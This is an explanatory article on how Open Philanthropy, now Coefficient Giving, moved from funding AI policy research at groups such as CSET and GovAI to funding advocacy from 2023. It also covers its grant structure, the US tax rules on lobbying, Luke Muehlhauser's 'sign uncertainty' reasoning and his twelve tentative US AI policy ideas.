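# Open Philanthropy's move from AI policy research grants to funding direct advocacy

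## Who the funder is and what counts as advocacy

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and adviser in San Francisco. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It funds global health, farm animal welfare, housing reform and biosecurity, among other causes, and is the largest funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI. Until 2022, its AI policy money went mainly to research, advice and training at places such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at Oxford. From 2023, it also hired staff to fund advocacy and supported groups that press for particular laws, while continuing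 to make research grants. People who follow the field disagree about whether this addition came too late, went too far or amounted to much.

That dispute depends partly on who decides on a grant and whose money pays for it. It also depends on where research ends and advocacy begins. US tax law counts fewer activities as advocacy than people do in ordinary speech.

### Who decides and who pays

The organisation began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, from before the change of name, listed several affiliates and noted that Good Ventures had no employees and relied on the research and recommendations of Open Philanthropy's staff. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* describes much the same arrangement under new names. Most staff work for two bodies that make no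 grants, and the grants come from other bodies.

| Body | Legal form | Part in a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving LLC | Limited liability company | Employs the staff who investigate and recommend grants |
| Coefficient Giving Research | Nonprofit research organisation | Employs most of the researchers |
| Good Ventures Foundation | Private foundation (a charity that lives on one donor's or family's money) | Pays |
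| Donor-advised funds | Accounts at public charities, which own the money and take the donor's advice | Pay |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc | 501(c)(3) public charity | Pays |
| Coefficient Giving Action Fund (earlier the Open Philanthropy Action Fund) | 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | Pays, including for lobbying organisations and ballot campaigns |

A grant usually starts with a staff member, the investigator, who talks to a potential grantee and writes up the case for colleagues. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator then submits a fuller write-up to a manager and senior leadership, who approve or reject it, often within two weeks. If they approve it, the recommendation goes to the body that will pay, for legal checks and formal approval. More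 than 99.5 per cent of grants that pass the internal stage are funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The manager and senior leadership therefore make the real decision, and the paying body mostly adds legal diligence.

The same people help oversee both stages. Coefficient Giving lists the Good Ventures Foundation among its "external funding partners", but Tuna chairs both the board of the LLC that recommends grants and the board of the foundation that pays for many of them, and Moskovitz sits on both. The LLC's other board members are Elie Hassenfeld, who co-founded GiveWell, and Alexander Berger, the chief executive. The foundation's third board member is Divesh Makan of the investment firm ICONIQ Capital, according to Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership*.

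The donors do not have to be persuaded of every grant. An earlier rule at Open Philanthropy required that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, could easily imagine supporting at least 90 per cent of a programme officer's grantmaking if they knew more. Up to 10 per cent could go ahead without meeting that test, through a much shorter approval process. Some senior staff still have small discretionary pools.

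Not all grant ideas come from applicants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by the organisation's AI staff, lists outside proposals, "often with some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator", renewals, and new organisations that staff help create because they see a gap. An AI policy group that the organisation funds may therefore owe its plan, or its existence, to a conversation with its staff. The list does not show how often that happens.

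Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving had to do with donors, not AI. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained in its press release of 18 November that it had moved from working mainly with one philanthropic partner to advising several, and had turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join. A month earlier, the AI programme had changed its name from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), this was partly because some people had wrongly concluded that the funder opposed AI development in general, since the programme's grants went mainly to reducing AI risks. The programme kept its three lines of work: technical safety research, AI governance and policy, and "capacity building", which means recruiting and training people for the field.

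### How much money there is

Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, its largest year. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of that, more than double the previous year's amount. So roughly four-fifths of the money still came from Moskovitz and Tuna in the year the organisation changed its name.

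Figures for AI are less complete. Technical AI safety research received $157 million through more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, according to the same letter. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives a broader 2024 total of $168 million, which covers technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding". None of these figures separates out spending on policy or advocacy.

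Good Ventures' available assets grew by roughly 50 per cent between the end of 2023 and December 2025, when Coefficient Giving announced that it expected to give significantly more across its portfolio. Much of the growth is going to causes other than AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put the commitments to GiveWell's global health recommendations alone at $4.5 billion over three years. In AI, the shortage is of people to investigate grants. According to the May 2026 post, having one fewer grantmaker usually means that millions of dollars "just sit in an account for another year". If the funder turned down a good advocacy group, the reason may therefore have been a lack of staff time to investigate the proposal, as well as or instead of an objection on principle.

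### From research to elections

Policy work ranges from study to campaigning. A single proposal can illustrate each step, such as a requirement that companies training advanced AI models report serious safety incidents to a government office.

Policy research studies how AI may develop and what governments could do about it. A researcher might collect past incidents and look at how airlines report near misses to learn whether a legal duty to report would reveal anything companies do not already disclose, and could conclude that it would not.

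Policy development turns an idea into a proposal detailed enough for lawmakers to debate and adopt. For an incident-reporting rule, somebody has to decide what counts as an incident, which companies the rule covers, how many hours they have to report, which office receives the report, whether it stays confidential, and what happens to a company that doesn't report. This work is slow and technical, and much of it looks like research, but the people doing it have already chosen the policy.

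Advocacy is work to get a policy adopted by persuading officials, the press or the public. For the incident rule, that could mean briefings for civil servants, opinion articles, an open letter from scientists, or a rally. Charities do this openly. *Using All the Tools in the Toolkit* (Bielak, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report on funding advocacy, describes a New Mexico charity that helped lead an annual march of small children into the state capitol to press legislators on early education.

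Lobbying is the part of advocacy that US tax law limits for charities, and the law defines it narrowly. Direct lobbying is communicating a position on specific legislation to legislators or their staff. Grassroots lobbying is communicating such a position to the public and urging people to act on it. An advertisement that asks readers to call their senator and demand a yes vote on an incident-reporting bill is therefore lobbying, but an article arguing that AI developers should report their accidents is not, because it doesn't address specific legislation. Ballot measures count as legislation and voters as legislators, so a ballot campaign is also lobbying.

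Efforts to influence executive branch rules mostly fall outside the tax definition of lobbying. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 a body called the Super Intelligence Force gave an official, Emil Michael, the job of establishing incident reporting mechanisms. If a charity spent a year persuading Michael to make reporting compulsory by administrative means, without seeking legislation, it would be doing direct advocacy but not lobbying for tax purposes.

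Electioneering means working for or against candidates. A group might buy advertisements for a candidate who has promised to vote for the incident rule, or against one who opposes it. Groups usually do this through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates or give to them. Hashim and Irwin describe one super PAC, Leading the Future, that started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. They also describe rival committees on the safety side, which had become a major source of campaign money by the autumn of 2026.

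The steps partly overlap. Under tax law, a proposal counts as "specific legislation" once an organisation supports or opposes it, even if no legislator has introduced it. A think tank that gives a senator's office its own draft of the incident bill and recommends adopting it may therefore be lobbying, even if it considers the work policy development. A published study may conclude that the legislature should pass the bill and still count as research, provided that it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own view and does not directly tell them to act. Technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing also does not count as lobbying.

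Incident reporting is a current example, since it appears in several of the bills that funders and grantees have argued over. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to adopt safety plans and made them answerable in court for catastrophic harm. Its lighter 2025 successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to keep safety plans and disclose serious incidents. Federal preemption efforts, beginning with a ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025, would block or override state laws like these.

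### What the tax rules allow

A 501(c)(3) public charity may do a limited amount of lobbying. Under the Internal Revenue Code, lobbying must be no "substantial part" of its activities, but the Code does not define that phrase numerically. Most charities can instead choose a numerical test under section 501(h). This lets them spend on lobbying up to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of their yearly budget for charitable purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000, and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. Under this test, an AI policy charity that spends $2 million a year can spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of that amount going to grassroots lobbying. It may not campaign for or against candidates for public office.

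A private foundation such as the Good Ventures Foundation has no such allowance. Section 4945 of the Code taxes a foundation's spending on lobbying or electioneering at 20 per cent, with a further tax of 100 per cent if the foundation does not correct the spending. A grant earmarked for lobbying counts as the foundation's own lobbying. In practice, foundations do not make such grants.

Private foundations may still fund charities that lobby. Under Treasury regulations, a foundation can give a public charity general support, meaning money for any of its lawful work, as long as they have no agreement that the money will go to lobbying. If the charity then spends part of its budget lobbying for the incident bill, within its own limit, the foundation owes no tax. A grant for a particular project is also tax-free for the foundation if it is no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget. If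 a $500,000 project on incident reporting includes $100,000 of lobbying, a foundation can give up to $400,000. The limit applies to each foundation separately, so two foundations can give $250,000 each and cover the whole project, including the lobbying, without paying tax.

"General support" to a 501(c)(3) may pay for a research fellow or free up other money for a lobbyist, and the entry in a grant database will look the same either way. A recipient's tax status limits how much it can lobby, but readers can learn very little from it about the recipient's advocacy, most of which requires no special status.

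Which body pays a grant can also matter to the grantee, particularly a young AI policy group that gets most of its income from this one funder. A charity generally has to get about a third of its support from the public to remain a public charity. If it falls short, it can become a private foundation and lose its lobbying allowance. Coefficient Giving warns recipients in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* that grants from the donor-advised funds count as public support, but grants from the Good Ventures Foundation or the Action Fund do not. When a grant involves lobbying, staff also ask when and where the grantee will have to disclose its funders.

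A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit for its social purpose and may do some electioneering as long as that is not its main activity, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Advocacy groups therefore often pair a charity for research and education with a 501(c)(4) for campaigning, and the funder has an Action Fund for the same reason. A private foundation can in principle give to a 501(c)(4), but only for charitable work and under close supervision, so it cannot use the gift to avoid the ban on lobbying.

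Being a limited liability company gives the staff more freedom. Karnofsky (2017) explained the choice in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, when the organisation left GiveWell. As a private foundation, it could have had tax-deductible operating costs, but its staff could have spent only limited time investigating or recommending some opportunities outside 501(c)(3) charities. Karnofsky and the board gave up the deduction so that staff could recommend investments in companies, grants to 501(c)(4) groups, and possibly political contributions, such as support for district attorney candidates who favoured criminal justice reform. He expected the vast majority of recommendations to stay within what a charity could receive. The freedom to invest has since raised a question about holding shares in AI companies while funding work on how to govern them. In October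 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would donate any equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

Before 2017, Open Philanthropy had recommended money for housing advocacy by Greater Greater Washington, a 501(c)(4). Berger recalls in the 2025 letter that in the early and mid-2010s many academics blamed zoning for high housing costs while almost nobody was organising to change it, and that a few small grants to campaigners made Open Philanthropy the biggest funder of the movement for more building. The organisation therefore had the legal means to pay for advocacy, and some practice in using them, at least six years before its AI programme began to do so, which means tax law cannot explain the programme's early preference for research.

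## The view that research should come first, 2015 to 2022

In these years, Open Philanthropy's staff did not know which AI laws would help, and they feared that a bad law passed early would do harm. In a 2015 review of AI risk, Open Philanthropy concluded that "advocating for regulation would be premature", because the risks and policy options were still poorly understood. The reviewers considered whether funding research might lead to premature regulation by drawing attention to the subject, but guessed that it would more likely prevent it. They expected careful study to make regulation more likely only where it proved necessary, and they thought governments would see less need to step in if computer scientists were visibly working on the risks.

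Karnofsky held much the same view in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when he announced that AI would become a priority. He thought that regulating AI at that point would "probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it could slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that grants for thinking about the misuse of AI would give recipients a reason to attract as much attention to it as they could, and that this attention might produce a law before anyone knew what the law should require. He still wanted to support institutions that would analyse in public whether and when governments should intervene, even if they ended up arguing against it for the foreseeable future.

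Karnofsky thought there was probably time for research to come first. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI", AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He also thought it could quite plausibly be more than a century away.

### Sign uncertainty

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance grants, set out the argument most fully in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). He found it hard to choose intermediate goals, which are nearer aims, such as a licensing law, that a funder pursues because they may improve the long-run outcome of AI. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might lower the risk of catastrophe, but it might also raise it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI development might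 make politics less zero-sum by speeding up economic growth, but it would leave less time to develop safeguards. For these goals and many others, Muehlhauser doubted whether grantees could succeed and whether success would be good for the world. He called the second doubt "sign uncertainty", because the effect could be positive or negative.

He illustrated the cost of that doubt with two imaginary grants of $1 million each, measuring the results in units of some social benefit.

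| Grant | No effect | +100 units | −100 units | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless if it fails | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Could backfire | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

Both grants have a 40 per cent chance of doing great good and a 60 per cent chance of disappointing. If the grant that could backfire disappoints, it has a one-in-three chance of doing harm instead of nothing, which doubles the cost of each unit of expected benefit. More generally, if *p* is the chance of the benefit and *q* is the chance of an equally large harm, the expected benefit is 100(*p* − *q*) units and each unit costs $10,000 / (*p* − *q*). With *p* at 40 per cent, raising *q* to 30 per cent raises the cost to $100,000 per unit. If *q* is also 40 per cent, the expected benefit is zero and such a grant is not worth making.

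This matters a great deal to Open Philanthropy because it practises "hits-based giving", backing long shots and accepting that most will fail. A grant that achieves nothing loses only the money spent on it, but one that does harm also cancels part of what the successes achieved. Muehlhauser added that he encountered the problem more often in AI governance than in some of the organisation's other fields, including technical research on AI alignment.

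The grant that could backfire still has a positive expected value, and it is twice as likely to do great good as great harm. Muehlhauser's case against such grants therefore depends on what else the money could do. Open Philanthropy wanted every grant to clear a threshold of benefit per dollar, but he acknowledged that it had not settled the threshold for work on the long-run future. The calculation implies that a funder should demand a better chance of success from advocacy than from research that is merely likely to be useless, not that it should avoid advocacy altogether. The numbers in the calculation are invented, and applying it to a real bill requires estimates of *p* and *q*, which the people involved could not agree on.

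Extending the example shows why research might come first. Suppose a study could warn the funder when the grant would do harm. The funder would then make the grant only 80 per cent of the time, so on average it would spend $800,000 and gain 40 units. Each unit would cost $20,000 instead of $50,000, not counting the cost of the study. No real study is that reliable, and this calculation leaves out the effects of delay. A bill that could pass this year may have no sponsor by the time the study comes out.

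### The shortage of people, goals and research questions

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser gave his own views to readers who already shared his concerns. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future should be a major moral priority. Muehlhauser wrote that since about 2015 his programme had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as fast as it wanted, and he described three bottlenecks.

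Very few people shared the programme's aim. Muehlhauser estimated that there were a few thousand longtermists in the world, based on a guess that about 6,500 people were active in effective altruism and a survey in which 40 per cent of effective altruists named the long-term future as their top cause. By comparison, the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters. Only a fraction of the longtermists had the skills for AI policy, so the great majority of his grants went to people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists and in some cases had never heard of the idea.

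A funder can work with people who don't care about the far future if it knows what it wants them to do. A former defence official, for example, can press for better testing of military AI. But Muehlhauser did not know whether most of the possible goals were worth pursuing. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, he found "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". They could not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, and he suspected that they agreed less than they had a few years earlier. He thought Open Philanthropy could act without a consensus, but he took the disagreement as a sign that nobody had a good answer.

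The obvious remedy was to pay researchers to find one, but the third difficulty was that few longtermists were available for the work. Muehlhauser also found it hard to write research questions that other people could take on, because the best way to approach a question often depends on why someone is asking it. For instance, a trade economist studying whether chip export limits would help American industry will look at different evidence from someone who wants to know whether they would reduce the chance of a catastrophe decades later. In a minority of cases, the research might also produce information that was dangerous to spread.

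Muehlhauser's answer was to build up people and institutions that would be useful whichever policies turned out to be right. Karnofsky had stated the same preference in 2016, for work that seemed "robustly likely to be useful". Muehlhauser advised longtermists to gain skills and credibility, particularly in government, so that they could act once the goals were clearer. They would be preparing for a possible "AI crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He expected many of the decisions to be made by security and technology officials in the United States and China, large technology companies and perhaps a few chipmakers.

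The plan depended on research eventually clarifying the goals, but Muehlhauser's own account gives reason to doubt that it was doing so. Several people, himself included, had worked on the problem for years, and he wrote that "it's not clear we have much better strategic clarity". He credited some work with helping, including forecasts of AI progress by OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, reports by CSET on semiconductors, and the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, but he judged the gain in clarity to be small. A funder that waits for research to clarify its goals may therefore wait a long time before acting. The other source of clarity he mentioned was watching events unfold, and people who try to pass a law see some of those events up close.

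AI policy groups also had less time than most of his forecast implied. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, three years after his post and a year before the earliest date in his range. The bill may not have been one of the decisions he had in mind, but the groups had to use what they understood by then to decide whether to support it.

### What the money bought

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made between 2015 and 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. It made 17 of them in 2020. By his rough estimate, 22 of the grants went almost entirely to governance work, and it accounted for less than 35 per cent of each of 11 others.

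By far the largest grant was the $55 million over five years that Open Philanthropy recommended to Georgetown University in January 2019 to launch CSET under Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence community's research agency. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the staff expected more frequent demands for government action if AI kept advancing, and thought the results would depend on how well officials had been advised. They also believed that national security circles cared too much about having better technology than other countries, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race. CSET was to supply reports and briefings with "practical policy options", and to train people for government posts.

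The staff listed as a risk of this grant that CSET could draw "premature regulatory attention" to AI, but they trusted CSET's leaders to be careful. So in its biggest policy grant of the period, Open Philanthropy accepted some of the danger Karnofsky had described in 2016, because it expected good advice to be worth the risk.

Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million in general support for CSET in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.9 million over three years, bringing the total to about $102 million. CSET reported that it had by then grown to more than 50 full-time staff and published more than 120 reports. It also reported that the White House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had cited its research, and that former staff were working at the National Security Council and in Congress.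 These are good signs that officials were reading CSET's work and hiring its people, but they don't show whether any official chose a different policy as a result.

Muehlhauser specifically praised CSET's work on the supply chain for advanced chips and the policy options that follow from it. He counted two reports, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* and *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, among the most informative research on AI governance since 2015. They were directly relevant to his forecast because he thought a few chip firms, and the countries where they are strong, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, might influence how AI develops.

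GovAI's work bore more directly on the problem of sign uncertainty, since its task was to learn more about how AI might develop and which goals would be worth pursuing. It began in 2018 within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in June 2021. Some of the money brought researchers together, such as the $450,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2020 for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, an earlier paper by three Oxford researchers, is an example of the style of work. In it, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) considered what would be unusual about making policy for machines far more intelligent than people. From this they drew a set of considerations that long-term AI policy ought to weigh, none of them specific enough to introduce as a bill.

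By July 2022, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. CSET had been awarded more than thirty times as much. "Research first" is therefore a loose description of the early strategy. The largest share of the money went to advising the US government on security and technology, even though the main obstacle was supposed to be not knowing which goals were good. Muehlhauser's bottlenecks are a reasonable explanation, since Washington had many capable security analysts but few people anywhere could do GovAI's kind of work. Other research grants also went to fairly concrete subjects. Open Philanthropy's *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung — AI Policy Analysis*, for example, records a March 2022 grant of about $444,000 to a German think tank for reports on where AI talent moves and how the global microchip supply chain works.

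Open Philanthropy launched the Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021 to change who worked in government. The announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, described the aim as growing the community of people working at the intersection of US policy and the funder's longtermist interests, especially in AI and biosecurity. The idea came from Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped to recruit staff for CSET. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience, and that he had found very few programmes to send them to.

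Of the 15 fellows in the first class, ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to executive agencies and two to the Senate. Open Philanthropy put the total cost at $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* offered most fellows in the second class a $105,000 stipend, plus training, mentoring and help finding a host office. By then Zwetsloot was turning the project into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which takes no policy positions and turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies.

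Horizon is neutral as an organisation, but a fellow in a congressional office works on that office's business. From the first round, Open Philanthropy told applicants that this would include drafting legislation and building coalitions. Open Philanthropy had not chosen the bills, and a senator or committee would direct the work, but it was funding people who could help write laws when its own staff thought they knew too little to recommend any. Journalists later questioned how much influence this gave Open Philanthropy.

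### The example of the Nunn-Lugar Act

Muehlhauser opened his 2020 post with a success from another field. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force that produced *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report by Ash Carter of Harvard and others on the danger of losing control of those weapons. David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, arranged for Carter to present the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then introduced legislation that paid for the former Soviet states to secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

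The episode seems to support the early strategy of funding research. Philanthropists paid scholars to study a neglected danger, and the scholars were ready when politicians needed them. But Carter did much more than publish. Muehlhauser quoted an account by Carter and William Perry, a colleague at Stanford, which says that Carter stayed behind after a briefing to draft the legislation with three Senate aides. Nuclear Threat Initiative (2012) says Carter, Perry and Hamburg were instrumental in getting it passed. Within a few weeks, the work had moved from policy research to policy development and then to persuasion, and the head of the foundation had made the introduction himself.

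It is also unclear how much the senators learned about what to do from the report. The Commonwealth Club credits Carter, Perry and their colleagues with the concept. But Carter and Perry wrote that Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already working on a similar scheme, and since they had little reason to play down their own part, their version seems more reliable. Nunn did need votes, and in remarks that the Clinton White House published, he recalled that an earlier version of the proposal had met overwhelming opposition in both the House and the Senate. After Carter's report, which had an "astounding effect", he and Lugar built a consensus in three to four weeks. The Senate passed the measure by 86 votes to 8.

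Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a study of what the philanthropists achieved, concludes that Nunn might have got a similar bill through without them, but "almost undoubtedly not as fast", and that the delay might have left nuclear material unsecured. On this reading, the foundations' money helped more by speeding up the bill and winning votes for it than by producing a new idea. That fits poorly with a strategy of holding back until the goals are clear.

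The goal in 1991, however, was clear. Hardly anyone thought that unguarded plutonium made the world safer, so there was little doubt that securing it would do more good than harm, and a donor could push hard for it. Muehlhauser believed that the effects of most AI proposals were less certain. He also warned readers not to rely on the comparison, which he had chosen only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. The example still shows that once he had found a goal he trusted, his programme would need people to write the bill and persuade legislators to vote for it.

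### Persuasion before 2023

Some of this persuasion was already under way. In a 2020 post, Muehlhauser described four kinds of grant: research into which goals were worth pursuing, training and advice for governments and companies, efforts to bring talented people into the field, and "research and advocacy" for the few goals Open Philanthropy had come to favour. One of those goals was to raise awareness of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system will work safely. As an example, he cited a report on how the Pentagon tests AI. Open Philanthropy had paid WestExec, a Washington consulting firm, $540,000 to produce and distribute it. The report dealt with "policy, process, and funding", and so included proposals that officials could adopt.

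In an earlier and clearer case, Open Philanthropy recommended $260,000 in August 2017 to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for "outreach" by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig was to finish a manuscript on the risks of new technology, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. The staff agreed with much of what he said and considered him "a particularly good person to spread this type of message". A year later, Open Philanthropy added $400,352 so he could keep promoting the ideas in the finished report, *Technology Roulette*, to American officials and to security leaders abroad. The CSET grant's criticism of the pursuit of technological superiority came from this report.

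These grants paid a respected insider to change officials' minds. That is advocacy in the ordinary sense, but probably not lobbying in the legal sense, since neither grant was for promoting a specific bill. The grants were small compared with the funding for CSET. They also avoided most of the risk in Muehlhauser's calculation, because it is hard to see how an admiral who worries more about accidents would make a catastrophe more likely. It is much less certain whether a law restricting AI developers would raise or lower that likelihood.

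Before 2023, the programme had no set of laws to ask for. In 2020 Muehlhauser had no concrete list of intermediate goals, because his expectations about their effects were still "in a great deal of flux". A year later he wrote that with more clarity about goals, Open Philanthropy could fund more of the people pursuing them effectively, whether or not they were longtermists. He published a list of policies in 2023.

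## The view that selected advocacy is worth funding, from 2023

Muehlhauser (2023) published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* on 17 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He began by recalling that he had written two years earlier that it was "difficult to know" which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. "Much has changed since then," he wrote, and he listed 12 goals for US policy that he tentatively thought would help.

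He never explicitly said what had changed. He wrote that many people had asked him for policy ideas after "recent AI advances and discussion", and that politics sometimes shifts quickly. A day later he added that he thought the United States over-regulated in general, but he favoured "ambitious and thoughtful regulation" of AI because half of the AI experts who answered one survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

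The reasons Muehlhauser gave were about AI itself and the attention it was getting. He did not credit the research his programme had paid for. He wrote that experts had begun to draft details for most of the ideas, so research probably helped, but that is an inference.

### The 12 ideas

Licensing is at the centre of the list. A company would need one licence to develop a "frontier" model, meaning one with highly general abilities above some threshold, and another to assemble the large numbers of advanced chips needed to train one. The government would also track where those chips were. Muehlhauser explained that these rules support the others. A developer could escape the rest of the system by training on undeclared machines if officials didn't know who had the chips, and officials would struggle to enforce rules about frontier models without knowing who was building them. With licensing,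 they could require safety tests, some by an independent auditor, and strong protection against theft.

Three more ideas would give the government direct means of control. The government would limit exports of frontier models to anyone abroad, perhaps starting with models trained on as much computing power as $1 billion could then buy. It would require advanced chips to have security features that could report how a chip was being used or switch it off remotely. It would also make sure somebody could quickly shut down a large computing cluster, for instance with a power switch that has no network connection for an attacker to exploit.

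The other five are more conventional. Developers would have to report certain incidents, often in confidence, and would face clearer liability for harm their systems cause. A narrow exception to antitrust law would let rival companies cooperate on safety and security. The government would also fund research on information security and on some kinds of safety work, such as alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and methods for testing what models can do.

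Muehlhauser wrote that these were his own opinions, not those of Open Philanthropy or of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. He sat on Anthropic's board but had no shares in the company and received no pay from it. He said that any of the ideas might turn out to be harmful and that, as far as he knew, none was detailed enough to implement immediately. He warned that the post "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone".

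His footnotes suggest that his caution was sincere. A year earlier he had weakly favoured government subsidies for chip factories and AI research. Now he weakly expected them to do harm, since they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, and he thought more analysis could change his mind again. In 2023 he was therefore willing to name goals even though he was still unsure whether policies would help or harm.

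He also left out laws that would only slow AI down, such as a rule barring developers from relying on "fair use" to train on copyrighted text. He expected the most dangerous period to come later, and thought being able to slow AI then mattered more than slowing it now. That helps explain why he included licences, trackers and switches, which would let a future government act on knowledge that nobody had in 2023. This reasoning resembles his earlier preference for people and institutions that would be useful whichever policies proved right, except that this time he wanted Congress or the executive branch to build the capacity by law.

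The economist Tyler Cowen disliked much of Muehlhauser's list, in a reply that a reader copied beneath it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Cowen could accept some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally, since new iPhones also need regulatory consent. But he thought the chip features might amount to "a complete surveillance society" and would drive a lot of activity underground, and he opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harm. He also predicted that the proposal would damage the reputation of effective altruism. In 2016, Karnofsky had also worried about driving research underground. Muehlhauser's chip tracking was meant to make underground research harder, but Cowen objected to that sort of measure, so a campaign for it could create opponents even if the policy would work.

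The post ended by inviting readers to fill in a form if they had skills, contacts or money to put into "further developing or advocating for" any of the ideas. The opinions in the post were Muehlhauser's own, but he and some of his colleagues at Open Philanthropy would read the responses.

### A separate job for advocacy

Five months later, *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks teams* (2023) announced more than 20 openings. Open Philanthropy's staff had turned down potentially promising opportunities because they lacked the time to investigate them. They also faced more opportunities than the year before, following "the global boom of interest in AI risk", while the field as a whole had less money. These reasons applied to several teams, including the biosecurity team.

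The job descriptions for the AI governance team were more specific. Open Philanthropy offered applicants for its general grantmaking post a choice of nine specialisations, including US policy development, which meant finding good policies and having them worked out "in enough detail to be advocated and implemented". It made advocacy for those policies a separate post "due to its high priority". The person hired would design the strategy, make the grants and later recruit a team. The work might include "working with lobbyists, and coordinating media campaigns". As examples of policies to advocate, the notice linked to Muehlhauser's 12 ideas, which he had published as his own tentative view less than half a year earlier.

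The new employee would probably direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year, and potentially much more later if the results seemed good. The whole AI governance team aimed to give away over $100 million a year. At $100 million, the advocacy post would account for 10% to 30% of the money.

Open Philanthropy did not expect to find anyone with long experience of AI policy advocacy, because hardly anyone had done it. It imagined hiring either someone from AI governance who was humble enough to learn from veteran advocates in other fields, or someone experienced in Washington who had a record of changing policy and understood the dangers of AI. It wanted experience of working "quickly, proactively, and forcefully" and said the role was "not an academic position." In 2021 Muehlhauser had advised people to build up skills and credibility for a time when the goals would be clearer, and the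 person hired for this role would start using them.

Muehlhauser further explained the timing in *AMA* (2023), a public question session that Ajeya Cotra, Julian Hazell and colleagues held that October. He had been unsure of his strategy for several years, and he had not wanted to hire people into jobs that might disappear when the strategy changed. "In retrospect, this was a mistake," he wrote, and he wished he had started to expand the team by 2021 at the latest. By 2022 he had so much to do that he had to hire anyway. Even with three recent recruits, the team was "turning down opportunities for lack of bandwidth constantly".

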